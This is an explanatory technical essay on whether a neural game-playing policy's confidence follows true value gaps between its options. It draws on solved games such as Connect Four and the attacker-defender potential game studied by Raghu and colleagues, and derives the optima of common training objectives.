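# Whether a neural policy's confidence follows the true value differences between its options

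## What does it mean for a policy's confidence to track value differences?

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each available option, and a program following it chooses according to those probabilities. In modern game-playing programs, the rule is usually a neural network, a long formula with many numbers that training adjusts until the outputs serve some goal. The network takes a description of the situation, such as the positions of the pieces on a board, and outputs one number for each option. People often read the resulting probabilities as the network's confidence. On that reading, when there are two possible moves, 95% on one means that it is much better than the other, and 52% means that they are about equally good.

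A policy's construction does not guarantee that its confidence tracks value differences. Testing whether it does in a given network requires the network's output and a trustworthy measure of how much better one option really is than another.

### From scores to probabilities

A policy network does not produce probabilities directly. It first gives each option a raw score, or logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which makes every result positive, and divides each result by their total, which makes them add up to 1. With two options, A and B, this gives

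probability of A = exp(score A) / (exp(score A) + exp(score B)).

Dividing the top and the bottom by exp(score A) leaves

probability of A = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score A − score B))).

The policy's probabilities depend only on the difference between the two options' scores. Scores of 3 and 1 give the same probabilities as scores of 1003 and 1001. This difference, score A minus score B, is called the logit difference. Its sign shows which option the policy favours, and its size shows how strongly.

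A logit difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 5 gives 99.3%. The curve flattens towards the top, so going from 2 to 3 adds about seven percentage points, while going from 5 to 6 adds less than half a point. Two choices that both show about 99% can therefore have quite different logit differences.

Confidence is the probability that the policy gives to the option it prefers. With two options it runs from 0.5 to 1.

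### Value and the value gap

The value of an option is the expected payoff of taking it, given a stated assumption about how play continues. For example, a chess move that forces a win only if the player then finds ten exact replies is worth a win under perfect play. If a beginner has to finish the game, a quieter move may be worth more. Comparisons with a solved game normally assume that both sides play perfectly from the next move on.

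The value gap between two options is the true value of one minus the true value of the other. Regret is the value lost by not choosing the best option. With two options, regret is zero for choosing the better one and equal to the size of the value gap for choosing the worse one.

Connect Four gives a concrete case. Two players drop discs into a grid of seven columns and six rows, and whoever first lines up four discs wins. *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (2025) counts the won, drawn and lost positions at each stage of the game. Seven positions are possible after the opening move. Under perfect play one of them is a win for the first player, two are draws and four are losses. (The board is symmetric, so the single winning move has to be the centre column.)

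If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, the value gap is 1 between the winning centre column and a drawing column, 2 between the centre and a losing column, and 0 between two losing columns. A policy whose confidence followed these gaps would favour the centre more strongly over a losing column than over a drawing one, and would give two losing columns equal probability.

### Why solved games permit the check

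In the strict sense, a game is solved if the result of every position under perfect play is known or can be computed. Game theorists also use the word more loosely, for games where only the result from the starting position is known. In Hex, a short proof shows that the first player wins on any square board with perfect play, but it doesn't give a winning strategy. In checkers, a computer analysis established that perfect play from the starting position leads to a draw, without determining the result of every other position. A test of a learned policy needs the strict sense, because an imperfect player reaches positions that perfect play never would.

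Most tasks don't provide the true value difference between options. A doctor who chooses between two treatments sees the outcome of only one, and that outcome also depends on luck and on everything done afterwards. Estimating the difference would require trying both options many times from the same starting point. A record of wins and losses has a similar weakness, since a loss at move 40 could come from a mistake at move 14 or at move 30.

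Raghu, Irpan and colleagues (2018) argued in *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?* that high scores on the usual benchmarks make it hard to see where errors occur, so they chose a test game in which the better choice can always be calculated. In this attacker-defender game, the defender repeatedly chooses which of two groups of pieces to destroy, and can always find the better choice by comparing the groups' potentials, which are exact weighted counts of their pieces. Their network's confidence rose with the difference in potential over a wide range, even where the network was wrong.

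Even when a game is solved, the experimenter must decide what counts as payoff. *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024) treats every Connect Four position as a win, a draw or a loss and gives no credit for winning quickly. Several moves can then share the best value, and the program breaks the tie by choosing the move nearest the centre, then the one furthest left. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) uses Pascal Pons's solver, which also returns the distance to the end of the game, meaning the fewest moves needed to force a win or the most moves by which a loss can be delayed. The solver computes this exactly, even though Connect Four has about 4.5 trillion possible positions.

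Whether a policy's confidence tracks value differences depends on how value is defined. Suppose one move wins in three moves, another wins in fifteen, and the policy puts 99% on the faster win. If only the result counts, the two moves have equal value, and the 99% doesn't reflect any difference between them. If speed also counts, the faster win is worth more, and the strong preference may be appropriate.

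### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Statements such as "the network knows how sure to be" run together several distinct properties:

- Picking the better option: the logit difference has the same sign as the value gap. The policy favours A whenever A is truly better.
- Tracking: confidence rises and falls with the size of the value gap.
- Calibration: among choices made with confidence p, a share p are correct. Of all the choices made at 80%, four in five turn out to be the better option.
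- Proportionality: the logit difference equals the value gap multiplied by a fixed positive number, so that doubling the gap doubles the logit difference.

The literature does not always distinguish calibration from tracking. When Raghu and colleagues asked whether their network's outputs were "calibrated" to the potential, they meant tracking as defined above, with high confidence where the potentials differ greatly and fifty-fifty where they are equal.

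The table below uses three imaginary policies to distinguish the properties. Each policy makes 100 choices at each of three value gaps, measured in points of payoff. All the figures are invented for illustration.

| Value gap | Flat policy: confidence | Flat policy: correct | Rising policy: confidence | Rising policy: correct | Proportional policy: confidence | Proportional policy: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
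| 0.5 | 80% | 80 of 100 | 85% | 65 of 100 | 62% | 100 of 100 |
| 1 | 80% | 80 of 100 | 90% | 80 of 100 | 73% | 100 of 100 |
| 2 | 80% | 80 of 100 | 99% | 95 of 100 | 88% | 100 of 100 |

The flat policy is 80% confident and right 80% of the time, however large the difference in value between its options. Its confidence is therefore perfectly calibrated but does not track value differences at all. Someone who sees the 80% can tell how often the policy is right, but not how much value a mistake would lose.

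The rising policy's confidence tracks value differences but isn't calibrated. It rises with the gap between the options' values, but it is too high at every gap, by 20 percentage points on the closest choices and by 4 on the clearest. A user could rely on it to tell close choices from clear ones, but would be misled by taking any of its percentages literally.

Both policies get 240 of their 300 choices right, but they differ in regret. The flat policy makes 20 errors at each gap, losing 10, 20 and 40 points, for a total of 70. The rising policy loses 47.5 points because most of its errors fall on choices where the gap is small. Regret depends only on the choices, so it would stay the same if the two policies exchanged confidence figures and kept their choices.

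In the proportional policy, the logit differences equal the value gaps of 0.5, 1 and 2, so the policy always favours the better option and its confidence tracks the gap exactly. But it is badly calibrated because it is underconfident. At a gap of 0.5, it has only 62% confidence in choices that are always right. Exact proportionality and exact calibration are incompatible in any two-option choice with a nonzero value gap. If logit differences are exactly proportional to value gaps, they always have the right sign and the policy never errs. Calibration would then require 100% confidence on every choice, which no finite logit difference produces. A network whose logit differences scatter around a multiple of the gap does make errors, mostly on close choices, and it can be nearly proportional and nearly calibrated.

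For confidence to track value differences, it only has to rise as the difference grows, not in proportion to it. The rising policy's logit differences are about 1.7, 2.2 and 4.6. The first doubling of the gap adds about 0.5 and the second adds 2.4, so the relation is far from linear. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) set a similar standard for models that answer questions about images. They expect the logit difference to move steadily, but not necessarily linearly, with the strength of the evidence for one answer over the other.

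Calibration also responds differently to rescaling the scores. Dividing every score by 2 halves every logit difference. The preferred option stays the same, choices keep their order from least to most confident, and a proportional relation stays proportional with a smaller constant, but calibration changes. For the rising policy, halving lowers confidence to about 70%, 75% and 91%, against 65%, 80% and 95% correct, so confidence is now within five points of accuracy at every gap. Because calibration can be improved this easily, it is weak evidence about what the scores represent. Kumaran and colleagues make the same point about calibration generally, that a well-calibrated score may still come from a rough preference that happens to predict correctness.

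Another difference is that calibration depends on which choices the policy faces. Suppose a policy is always 80% confident but is right 65%, 80% and 95% of the time at small, medium and large value gaps. It is calibrated over an equal mixture of the three, because its average accuracy is 80%. If it faces only the small gaps, it is still 80% confident but is right 65% of the time.

### Choosing, being right and winning

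Three different probabilities can attach to the same move, and all of them sometimes go by the name of confidence.

A policy gives each option a probability of being chosen. If a program draws its moves at random from its policy, it picks an option with 80% probability four times in five, however good or bad that option is. This randomness can serve purposes unrelated to doubt. In rock-paper-scissors, the best policy gives each option one third, and the even split doesn't reflect doubt about which option is correct. Designers also add randomness to gather varied experience. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, chose its early moves at random, in proportion to how often its search had visited them, to keep the openings diverse.

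Unlike the probability of choosing an option, the probability of being right depends on the true values as well as on the policy. Kumaran and colleagues use "confidence" in this second sense, to mean the probability that a model's own answer is correct. They point out that a large logit difference shows that the model strongly favours one answer, but not how that preference arose. The probability of choosing an option matches the probability of being right only where the policy is calibrated.

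Many game programs also forecast the result of the game. AlphaGo Zero's network has two outputs, a probability for each legal move and a number that estimates the chance of winning. The network in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) likewise has one output for the probabilities of the legal moves and another for the chances of a win, a loss and a draw. Researchers call the part that forecasts the result a value network, or a value output if it shares a network with the policy.

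The forecast concerns the position, while the policy compares the moves available in it. If every move loses, an accurate forecast of winning is close to 0%, but the policy may still put 95% on one move. If two moves are equally certain to win, the forecast is close to 100%, and the policy may split evenly between them. The probability the policy gives a move therefore doesn't show whether the outlook is good or poor.

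To estimate the value gap between two options, one can apply a value network to the position after each option and subtract one forecast from the other. But this estimate includes the network's own errors, and a policy and a value output trained on the same games can share the same mistakes. The policy's confidence can therefore follow the estimated gap even when both outputs are wrong about the game.

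## What did the first check against an exact potential find?

Confidence was a side topic in the attacker-defender study by Raghu and colleagues (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2018). They mainly wanted to compare training methods and to find the exact choices at which a trained network went wrong. Their check of confidence against potential is two sentences and one captioned figure in an appendix. How much we can conclude from it depends on what the potential measures, how the network learned to play and where it failed.

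### The game and its potential

The board has levels numbered from 0 to K, and the game begins with pieces at various levels. On each turn the attacker divides the remaining pieces into two sets, A and B. The defender destroys one set, and every piece in the other moves up one level. The attacker wins as soon as any piece reaches level K, and the defender wins by destroying every piece before that happens. A game lasts at most K turns, because every piece that survives a turn moves up. Mathematicians also call this the tenure game.

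If all the pieces start at level 0, a good defence is to always destroy the set with more pieces. This at least halves the number of pieces each turn, so if there are fewer than 2^K at the start, none can survive the K turns it needs to reach the top.

One piece near the top can be more dangerous than several near the bottom, so the potential weights pieces by level instead of just counting them. A piece at level l has weight 2^−(K−l), which is 1 at the top level and halves with each level down. The potential of a set is the sum of its pieces' weights. With K = 4, a piece has weight 0.0625 at level 0, 0.125 at level 1, 0.25 at level 2 and 0.5 at level 3.

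Raghu and colleagues take their main theorem from the mathematician Joel Spencer. If the potential of the whole board is below 1, the defender can force a win. If it is 1 or more, the attacker can. The defender's winning strategy is to destroy whichever set has the higher potential, and the proof that it works is short:

1. Let A be the set with the higher potential. The two potentials add up to less than 1, so the potential of B is below 0.5.
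2. The defender destroys A, and the pieces in B move up one level. Moving up one level doubles a piece's weight, so the new potential of the board is twice that of B, which is still below 1.
3. The same argument applies on every later turn, so the potential of the board never reaches 1.
4. A single piece at level K would have a potential of 1 by itself. No piece can therefore reach the top, and the defender destroys the last of them within K turns.

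In the attacker's half of the theorem, the potential is at least 1 and no piece has reached the top yet. The attacker fills set A from the highest level downwards until its potential is exactly 0.5. The total cannot skip past 0.5, because 0.5 and the total so far are both whole multiples of the next piece's weight. The remaining pieces then have a potential of at least 0.5 too. Whichever set the defender destroys, the other set's potential doubles to 1 or more. An empty board has a potential of 0, so the defender can never clear the board.

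This example, which is not from the study, shows how the defence works. With K = 4 and one piece on each of levels 0, 1, 2 and 3, the total potential is 0.9375. The attacker puts the level 3 piece in one set (potential 0.5) and the other three pieces in the other (0.4375). The defender destroys the level 3 piece, and the other three move up to levels 1, 2 and 3. If both players keep doing this, the board is empty after four turns. If the defender had destroyed the other set on any turn, the level 3 piece would have reached level 4 and the attacker would have won.

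The game is therefore solved, since adding up the weights gives the result of any position under perfect play and a best choice for the defender. Raghu and colleagues show that the number of positions with a potential of exactly 1 grows roughly like 2 to a power proportional to K squared, so memorising the answers isn't practical for large K.

### The network and its opponents

The defender network receives the number of pieces at each level of set A, followed by the same counts for set B. That makes 2(K + 1) input numbers, or 42 when K = 20. Between the input and the output, the network has two hidden layers of 300 units each.

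A correct defender needs far less than this. It only has to multiply each count by the right weight, add up the results for each set and subtract one total from the other, which a network with no hidden layers can do. If such a network learned the right weights, its logit difference would be a constant multiple of the potential difference, so it would never favour the lighter set and its confidence would track the potential difference exactly.

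Training did not reliably produce such a network. Raghu and colleagues used three reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn from rewards for winning and losing and are never shown the correct choice. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) and advantage actor-critic (A2C) adjust the probabilities of the choices directly. A deep Q-network (DQN) learns to estimate the payoff of each option and normally picks the highest. Without hidden layers, PPO and A2C performed poorly on the harder settings, while DQN did fairly well. Adding hidden layers made results better and less variable, but performance still dropped as the game became harder.

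Two settings control the difficulty. A starting potential close to 1 leaves the defender little room for error. A larger K makes games longer, so the network has to learn about more choices from each win or loss. The researchers trained each algorithm from three different random starting points at each setting. A2C gave the worst and most variable results as K changed.

In these baseline experiments, the attacker was a hand-written program. It usually played optimally, dividing the pieces as evenly as it could. Occasionally it used a weaker strategy, which Raghu and colleagues call "disjoint support", and gave the lighter set 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the total potential, with the percentage drawn at random each turn. The researchers added these uneven divisions so that the defender would face a wider range of choices and learn a more general strategy.

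### Confidence rose with the potential difference, even on errors

To check the network's confidence, Raghu and colleagues plotted each choice as a dot, with the potential difference between the two sets on one axis and the network's confidence on the other. Dots were green where the network favoured the correct set and red where it favoured the wrong one. A second plot removed the signs from the same data to compare the size of the potential difference with the network's confidence in the set it favoured. The researchers found it remarkable that confidence increased with the potential difference "over a wide range, even when the model is wrong".

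On correct choices, a user would hope to see confidence rise with the difference in potential between the two sets. On errors, this pattern means that the network tended to be more certain when its choice was further from the right one in potential. A network that gives pieces at one level far too much weight could behave this way. High confidence in a network with this pattern is a sign that the two sets differ a lot, but it doesn't by itself show that the network has picked the right one. It could still be a useful sign of correctness if errors were rare at large differences, but Raghu and colleagues don't report how often the network was right at each size of difference.

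The figure is weak evidence for other reasons too. Neither the text nor the caption gives the algorithm, the value of K, the number of choices plotted or the attacker that produced them. The algorithm matters because a DQN outputs estimated payoffs, which someone would have to convert into probabilities, and the steepness of any relation would depend on that conversion. The number of networks matters because the training runs varied, so if all the dots come from a single network, another run might have given a different picture. Dots from the same game are also not independent of each other.

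The researchers also don't report a correlation, a fitted slope, or the average confidence for small, medium and large differences, so readers have to judge the strength of the relation by eye, separately for the green and the red dots.

The plots also cannot rule out that the network simply became more certain whenever pieces stood near the top, however the attacker divided them. The potential difference between two sets can't be larger than the potential of the whole board, so large differences only occur on boards with a lot of potential. Such a network's confidence would therefore also rise with the potential difference across a mixed sample of boards. Comparing different divisions of boards with the same total potential would separate the two explanations, but Raghu and colleagues report no such comparison.

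### Potential difference is not payoff difference

If payoff means winning or losing, even a perfect relation between confidence and the potential difference would not show that confidence follows the difference in payoff. A second proof of the theorem makes clear that the potential measures something other than winning or losing.

If the defender flips a fair coin each turn to decide which set to destroy, each piece has a 50% chance of surviving the turn, whichever set the attacker puts it in. A piece at level l must survive K − l turns to reach the top, so it does so with probability 2^−(K−l), which equals its weight. The potential of the board is therefore the expected number of pieces that would reach the top against this defender if play continued after the first arrival.

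If the attacker could force a win, at least one piece would reach the top against every defence, including every sequence of coin flips, so the expected number of arrivals would be at least 1. A potential below 1 rules this out. One of the two players can always force a win, so in that case it must be the defender.

By the same reasoning, the expected number of arrivals under random defence from the next turn on is twice the potential of B if the defender destroys A, and twice the potential of A if the defender destroys B. So if an option's value is the expected number of pieces it keeps from the top under that defence, the potential difference between A and B is exactly half the value gap.

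If both sides play perfectly from the next turn on, all that matters about each set is whether its potential is below 0.5. If the defender destroys A, B's potential doubles, so the defender keeps a forced win if B's potential was below 0.5 and is therefore still less than 1. The choice decides the game when exactly one of the two sets has a potential of at least 0.5. If both are below 0.5, the defender wins either way, and if both are at 0.5 or above, the attacker does. With a win worth 1 and a loss worth −1, the value gap between the two options is either 2 or 0 in size, while the potential difference can take many values.

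The table applies both definitions to two positions with K = 4. The figures are illustrative calculations, not results from the study. For the coin-flipping defender, they assume the attacker always separates the highest piece from the rest, which gives the attacker the best possible chance in these positions.

| | Levels 2 and 1 (set A) against level 0 (set B) | Level 3 (set A) against levels 2, 1 and 0 (set B) |
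|---|---|---|
| Potential of A | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Potential of B | 0.0625 | 0.4375 |
| Potential difference | 0.3125 | 0.0625 |
| Result if the defender destroys A, then perfect play | Defender wins | Defender wins |
| Result if the defender destroys B, then perfect play | Defender wins | Attacker wins |
| Attacker's chance after A is gone, then coin flips | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| Attacker's chance after B is gone, then coin flips | 75% | 100% |

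The potential difference is five times as large in the first position as in the second, but either choice in the first keeps a forced win. In the second, the sets look almost equal, but the choice decides the game. If the defender makes later choices by coin flip, the first position's choice matters more. The wrong choice there adds 62.5 percentage points to the attacker's chance of winning, compared with 12.5 in the second position, where the defender is likely to lose anyway.

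A network whose confidence followed the potential difference would be more confident in the first position than in the second. That order is right if the defender plays randomly afterwards, but wrong if the defender plays perfectly. A trained network plays somewhere between these extremes, so how much a choice affects its results depends on the mistakes it is likely to make later.

In the four-turn game described earlier, the potential difference doubles each turn, from 0.0625 to 0.5. The value gap under perfect play stays the same, because on every turn the wrong choice loses immediately and the right one keeps the win. Confidence would therefore stay level if it followed the value gap, but rise each turn if it followed the potential difference.

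Still, in a position the defender can win, the choice decides the game exactly when the potential difference is at least 1 minus the board's potential. If the board has a potential of 0.95, any difference of 0.05 or more is decisive. At 0.6, the difference must be at least 0.4, and below 0.5 no division is decisive. Among boards with the same total potential, larger differences are therefore more likely to be decisive, which could explain some of the rise in confidence that Raghu and colleagues saw. They plotted decisive and harmless choices together, so their figure doesn't show whether the network was any more confident when the result depended on its choice.

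### More correct choices, but fewer wins

Another experiment in the study showed that the distinction between potential and payoff matters in practice. Raghu and colleagues trained a defender by reinforcement learning and saved every position it met. They then trained a second network of the same design by supervised learning on these positions, each labelled with the correct choice, and compared the two networks on individual choices and on whole games.

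The supervised network chose the correct set more often, but the reinforcement learning network received a higher average reward at every difficulty setting tested, and its lead grew with K.

To explain this, the researchers sorted the mistakes by their consequences. They call a mistake fatal if it turns a forced win into a forced loss. This happens when the board's potential is below 1, one set has a potential of at least 0.5, and the defender destroys the other set. They also counted a wider category, terminal mistakes, which are all cases where one set is above 0.5, the other is below, and the defender destroys the lighter one. These include boards with a potential of 1 or more, where the attacker could have forced a win but divided the pieces badly and gave the defender a chance to escape.

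Although the reinforcement learning network made more mistakes overall, it made fewer of these two kinds, especially when K was large. Raghu and colleagues suggest this is why it got better results.

A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Two defenders each make 1,000 choices over 100 games, all starting from positions they can win. The first destroys the lighter set 200 times, but never when the choice decides the game, so it is right 80% of the time and wins all 100 games. The second makes only 50 mistakes, but each is in a different game and turns a winning position into a losing one. It is right 95% of the time but loses 50 games against an attacker who plays perfectly.

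The count of fatal mistakes may not be the whole explanation. The supervised network learned from positions that the other network had reached. In its own games, its choices could lead to positions unlike those, and it may have made more serious mistakes there. That would explain how the fatal mistakes arose, but the share of correct choices would still be a poor guide to the share of games won.

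An optimal attacker makes the two sets as equal as possible, so the potential difference is often small when the defender faces a decisive choice early in the game. In the four-turn example, the first decisive choice is between potentials of 0.5 and 0.4375. A network whose confidence follows the potential difference would be close to 50% there. Someone who took low confidence to mean that either option would do could overlook a choice that decides the game.

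### Worse results against an easier attacker

The strongest sign that the networks had not learned the general rule was their performance against a new opponent. Raghu and colleagues trained defenders only against the optimal attacker, with a starting potential of 0.95 and K set to 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25. These defenders did well against that attacker but clearly worse against one that always makes uneven divisions, even though the second attacker is in theory easier to beat. In tests during training, performance against the uneven attacker also levelled off at a lower point.

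Irpan (2018), one of the co-authors, cited this result in an essay on the difficulties of deep reinforcement learning as an example of how narrow a learned policy can be. He explained that when the attacker's behaviour is fixed, it in effect becomes part of the environment, so the network can learn to do well without learning to defend against other attackers.

The uneven attacker may have exposed the problem because a defender trained only on nearly even divisions has had little practice with lopsided ones. On a board with a potential of 0.95, an exactly even division puts 0.475 in each set. Whichever set the defender destroys, the next board has a potential of 0.95 again, so neither choice loses. An uneven division puts at least 0.57 in the heavier set, so the first choice can lose the game. If the defender destroys the heavier set, the potential falls to between 0.19 and 0.76 and the game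 becomes easier. This explanation is an inference from the rules, but it fits the researchers' own reason for including uneven divisions in their baseline training.

These defenders must also have made errors at large potential differences. From a starting potential of 0.95, a defender can lose only after a fatal mistake. Against the uneven attacker, that means destroying a set with at most about 40% of the board's potential and sparing the one with at least 60%. A network that erred only on close comparisons would not lose these games. The study doesn't report how confident the defenders were when they made these mistakes.

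Training against a more varied opponent helped. In one experiment, the attacker was also a neural network, and it and the defender learned by playing each other. To make this practical, Raghu and colleagues proved that an optimal attacker only needs to choose one level. All pieces above that level go into one set, all pieces below it go into the other, and the pieces on it are split between the two. Over eight training runs, defenders trained against this kind of attacker did noticeably better against the uneven attacker than defenders trained only against the optimal program, even though neither group had trained against the uneven strategy.

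The researchers also trained a single network for both roles. As the defender, it judged which of two sets had the higher potential and destroyed that set. As the attacker, it used the same judgement to look for an even split. It first split the pieces in the middle, judged which side had the higher potential, moved the split into that side, and repeated this until the split stopped moving. When tested against the hand-written attacker, defenders trained this way clearly outperformed those trained against that attacker. One possible reason is that the search made the network compare many uneven sets on the way to each even one.

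Defenders also did worse when the game itself changed. When Raghu and colleagues tested defenders on boards with a potential of 0.99, those trained at the lowest potentials did worst. Defenders trained with a large K did worse on boards with fewer levels, and the drop grew with the difference in K. Destroying the set with the higher potential works equally well in all these cases, so a network that had learned this rule would not have been affected.

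### Pieces valued below an empty set

Because their networks did worse against the uneven attacker, Raghu and colleagues tested whether the networks had learned even the simplest rule of thumb. If one set is empty and the other contains a piece, the defender should destroy the piece. Destroying the empty set removes nothing and lets the piece move up. A player can see this without knowing the weights.

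For each value of K, the researchers paired the empty set with each single-piece set, one per level, and counted how often the network chose to destroy the empty set. The networks made this mistake at some levels, and at a larger share of levels when K was larger.

This limits how closely the networks' scores can have followed potential. Any piece, however low, has positive potential, and the empty set has none. A network whose logit difference always had the same sign as the potential difference would therefore pass all of these tests. The confidence figure shows a trend across many choices, which can exist even if the network misranks some simple pairs.

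How serious the mistakes were depends on which levels they occurred at. With K = 20, a piece at level 0 has a potential of less than one millionth, so even a tiny error in the scores could make the network favour the empty set. With K = 5, the smallest potential is about 0.03. If most of the mistakes involved pieces near the bottom, the increase with K would be unsurprising, and a single mistake would not change the result if play were perfect afterwards. A mistake about a piece one level below the top would lose the game at once. Raghu and colleagues report only the share of levels affected, which doesn't distinguish these cases.

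Even mistakes near the bottom can become serious if they are repeated. When only one piece remains, every division sets it against the empty set, so the defender faces the same kind of choice each turn. A network that made the mistake at every level would let a single piece climb from level 0 to the top.

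## Does training give a policy any reason to make its confidence follow value differences?

Raghu and colleagues trained their networks on wins and losses, or on labels for the better set. Neither method trained the networks to match confidence to potential, so any link between the two had to arise as a by-product.

Training adjusts a network's parameters to maximize or minimize one quantity, the objective. The objective's optimum is the output that would score best if the network could represent any output and had unlimited data. This optimum can be calculated exactly, and it shows what the network's probabilities would mean if training fully succeeded. Real networks stop short of the optimum, and in some cases that is the only reason their confidence tracks anything.

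In the formulas below, A is the better of two options, B is the other, p is the probability the policy gives to A, and the gap is the value of A minus the value of B. The log-odds of A are ln(p / (1 − p)), which equals the logit difference between A and B. The numerical examples are illustrative calculations, not measurements.

### Imitating the best move

In supervised learning of the best move, each training position is labelled with the correct option. The usual objective is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the labelled option. The loss is 0.11 if that probability is 90%, 0.69 if it is 50%, and 4.6 if it is 1%.

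Suppose some training examples look the same to the network, and a share q of them are labeled A. If the network gives A probability p, its average loss on these examples is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). The slope of this loss is zero only where p equals q, so the best output is the true frequency of the label. Statisticians call a loss with this property proper. Squared error is also proper (*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, 2023).

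In a solved game, the position determines the label, so q is either 0 or 1. The optimal policy therefore puts 100% on the correct option at every position, however small the value difference. Even tied options can get 100% and 0%. For example, one of the Connect Four programs described earlier breaks ties in favour of the centre, so a network that imitated it perfectly would put 100% on the central move even when another move was just as good.

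Limited capacity can make a network's confidence follow the value gap. Suppose the network can only estimate the gap with a typical error of 0.2, and that true gaps of all sizes and both signs are equally common. When the estimate is 0.1 in favour of A, A is better 69% of the time. When the estimate is 0.4, A is better 98% of the time. Outputting these frequencies minimises the loss, so the network's confidence would rise with its estimate, and loosely with the true gap. A more accurate network would be close to 100% confident in both cases, so its confidence would track the gap less.

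A policy's confidence will follow value differences only if the choices between options of similar value are also the hard ones. In chess, a move can win a queen through a sequence too long for the network to calculate. The difference in value between that move and the alternatives is then large, but the network's confidence should be low.

A proper loss does encourage calibration. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, note that the usual argument assumes the network can output the true probabilities, which real networks usually can't. They prove that a weaker condition is enough: a finished network is close to calibrated if no simple, smooth adjustment of its outputs would reduce the loss by much. But a calibrated network's confidence needn't follow the value differences between options, as the flat policy in the first section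 showed.

### Maximising expected reward

A policy that chooses A with probability p has an expected payoff of

value of B + p × gap.

When a policy chooses between two options, its expected payoff is a straight line in p, the probability it gives the first option. If the first option is worth more than the second, the payoff is highest at p = 1, whether the gap in value is 0.001 or 1. If the gap is zero, every value of p is equally good. *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum et al., 2017) states the general result that when one option is best, the optimal policy gives it probability 1.

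Training takes time to get there, though, and it moves faster when the gap is large. Policy gradient methods change the scores in small steps, each in the direction that raises the expected payoff fastest. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) shows that an option's score changes in proportion to its probability multiplied by the difference between its reward and the policy's average reward. With two options, each step therefore raises A's score by step size × p(1 − p) × gap and lowers B's by the same amount.

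For a policy that starts at 50%, these steps can be added up. If s is the number of steps multiplied by the step size, and the steps are small, the logit difference D satisfies

D + (exp(D) − exp(−D)) / 2 = gap × s.

This formula is a derivation from the update rule, not a result that Mei and colleagues report. It gives the following confidence levels:

| Gap | s = 100 | s = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
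| 0.01 | 62% | 99.5% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 99.95% |
| 1 | 99.5% | 99.995% |

After moderate training, confidence follows the value gap well. After long training, confidence is close to 100% in all three choices, although their logit differences are still in the right order (5.2, 7.6 and 9.9).

The right-hand side of the formula is the gap multiplied by the amount of training, so ten times as much training has the same effect as a gap ten times as large. In a task with many positions, the update also depends on how often the policy reaches each one, so the policy may be highly confident because a position is common rather than because the choice is important.

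Mei and colleagues prove that the payoff lost by not always choosing the best option shrinks in proportion to one over the number of training steps, and no faster. Their proof assumes exact gradients and a separate score for every option in every position. Even under these assumptions, training can take exponentially long in some tasks, and the policy can mostly choose an inferior option for much of that time, according to the survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023). When options share features, as they do in a neural network, the guarantee needs further conditions. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) gives such conditions for a simple linear model.

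### Adding an entropy bonus

Designers often add a bonus for randomness so that the policy keeps trying different options. The bonus is a weight t multiplied by the policy's entropy, which for two options is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). Entropy is 0.69 at fifty-fifty and falls to 0 at certainty. The objective becomes

value of B + p × gap + t × entropy.

The optimum takes three steps to find:

1. A small increase in p raises the expected payoff at a rate equal to the gap.
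2. The same increase changes the bonus at a rate of −t × ln(p / (1 − p)), which is a loss once p is above 0.5.
3. At the optimum the two effects cancel, so ln(p / (1 − p)) = gap / t.

There is only one such point, because the entropy curve bends downwards everywhere. With t = 0.1, a gap of 0.2 gives log-odds of 2 and a confidence of 88%. A gap of 0.05 gives 62%, and a gap of 0.5 gives 99.3%.

Training with an entropy bonus gives the policy a reason to make its confidence follow the value gap. Mei and colleagues show that, for any number of options, the optimal policy is the softmax of the rewards divided by the bonus's weight, so the log-odds between any two options are exactly proportional to the difference in their rewards. They also prove that training approaches this optimum exponentially fast.

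In the first example, the policy leaves 12% on the worse option only because the bonus rewards this, not because there is a 12% chance that the option is better. The percentage also depends on the bonus weight t, which the designer picks. With a gap of 0.02, the policy puts 55% on the better option if t = 0.1 and 88% if t = 0.01. Some designers lower t during training, which raises confidence at every gap.

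A related objective penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy, such as one that an earlier stage of training produced. The penalty is t multiplied by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, derive the optimum: each option's reference probability multiplied by exp(reward / t), rescaled so that the results add up to 1. For two options, this means

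log-odds = reference log-odds + gap / t.

If the reference policy puts 90% on B, its log-odds for A are −2.2. A value gap of 0.2 in A's favour, with t = 0.1, adds 0.2/0.1 = 2 and raises them to −0.2, so the optimal policy still gives B, the worse option, 55%. The gap can be recovered from the change in log-odds, but not from the final confidence alone. A reference policy that gives every option the same probability brings back the ordinary entropy bonus, as *Soft Q(λ)* (2026) notes.

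In tasks with several steps, the formula still holds, but "value" means something different. In *Viability of Future Actions* (2025), the optimal policy is the softmax of "soft" values divided by the weight t. Nachum and colleagues show that these soft values include both the rewards and the entropy bonuses the policy can collect later. Suppose A and B both lead to a certain win worth 1, but only one move is available after A, while two equally good moves are available after B. The ordinary values of A and B are equal, but B's soft value is higher by t × ln 2 because the policy can choose at random between the two later moves. Dividing by t leaves log-odds of ln 2 in favour of B, so the optimal policy gives B a probability of 67% whatever the weight is.

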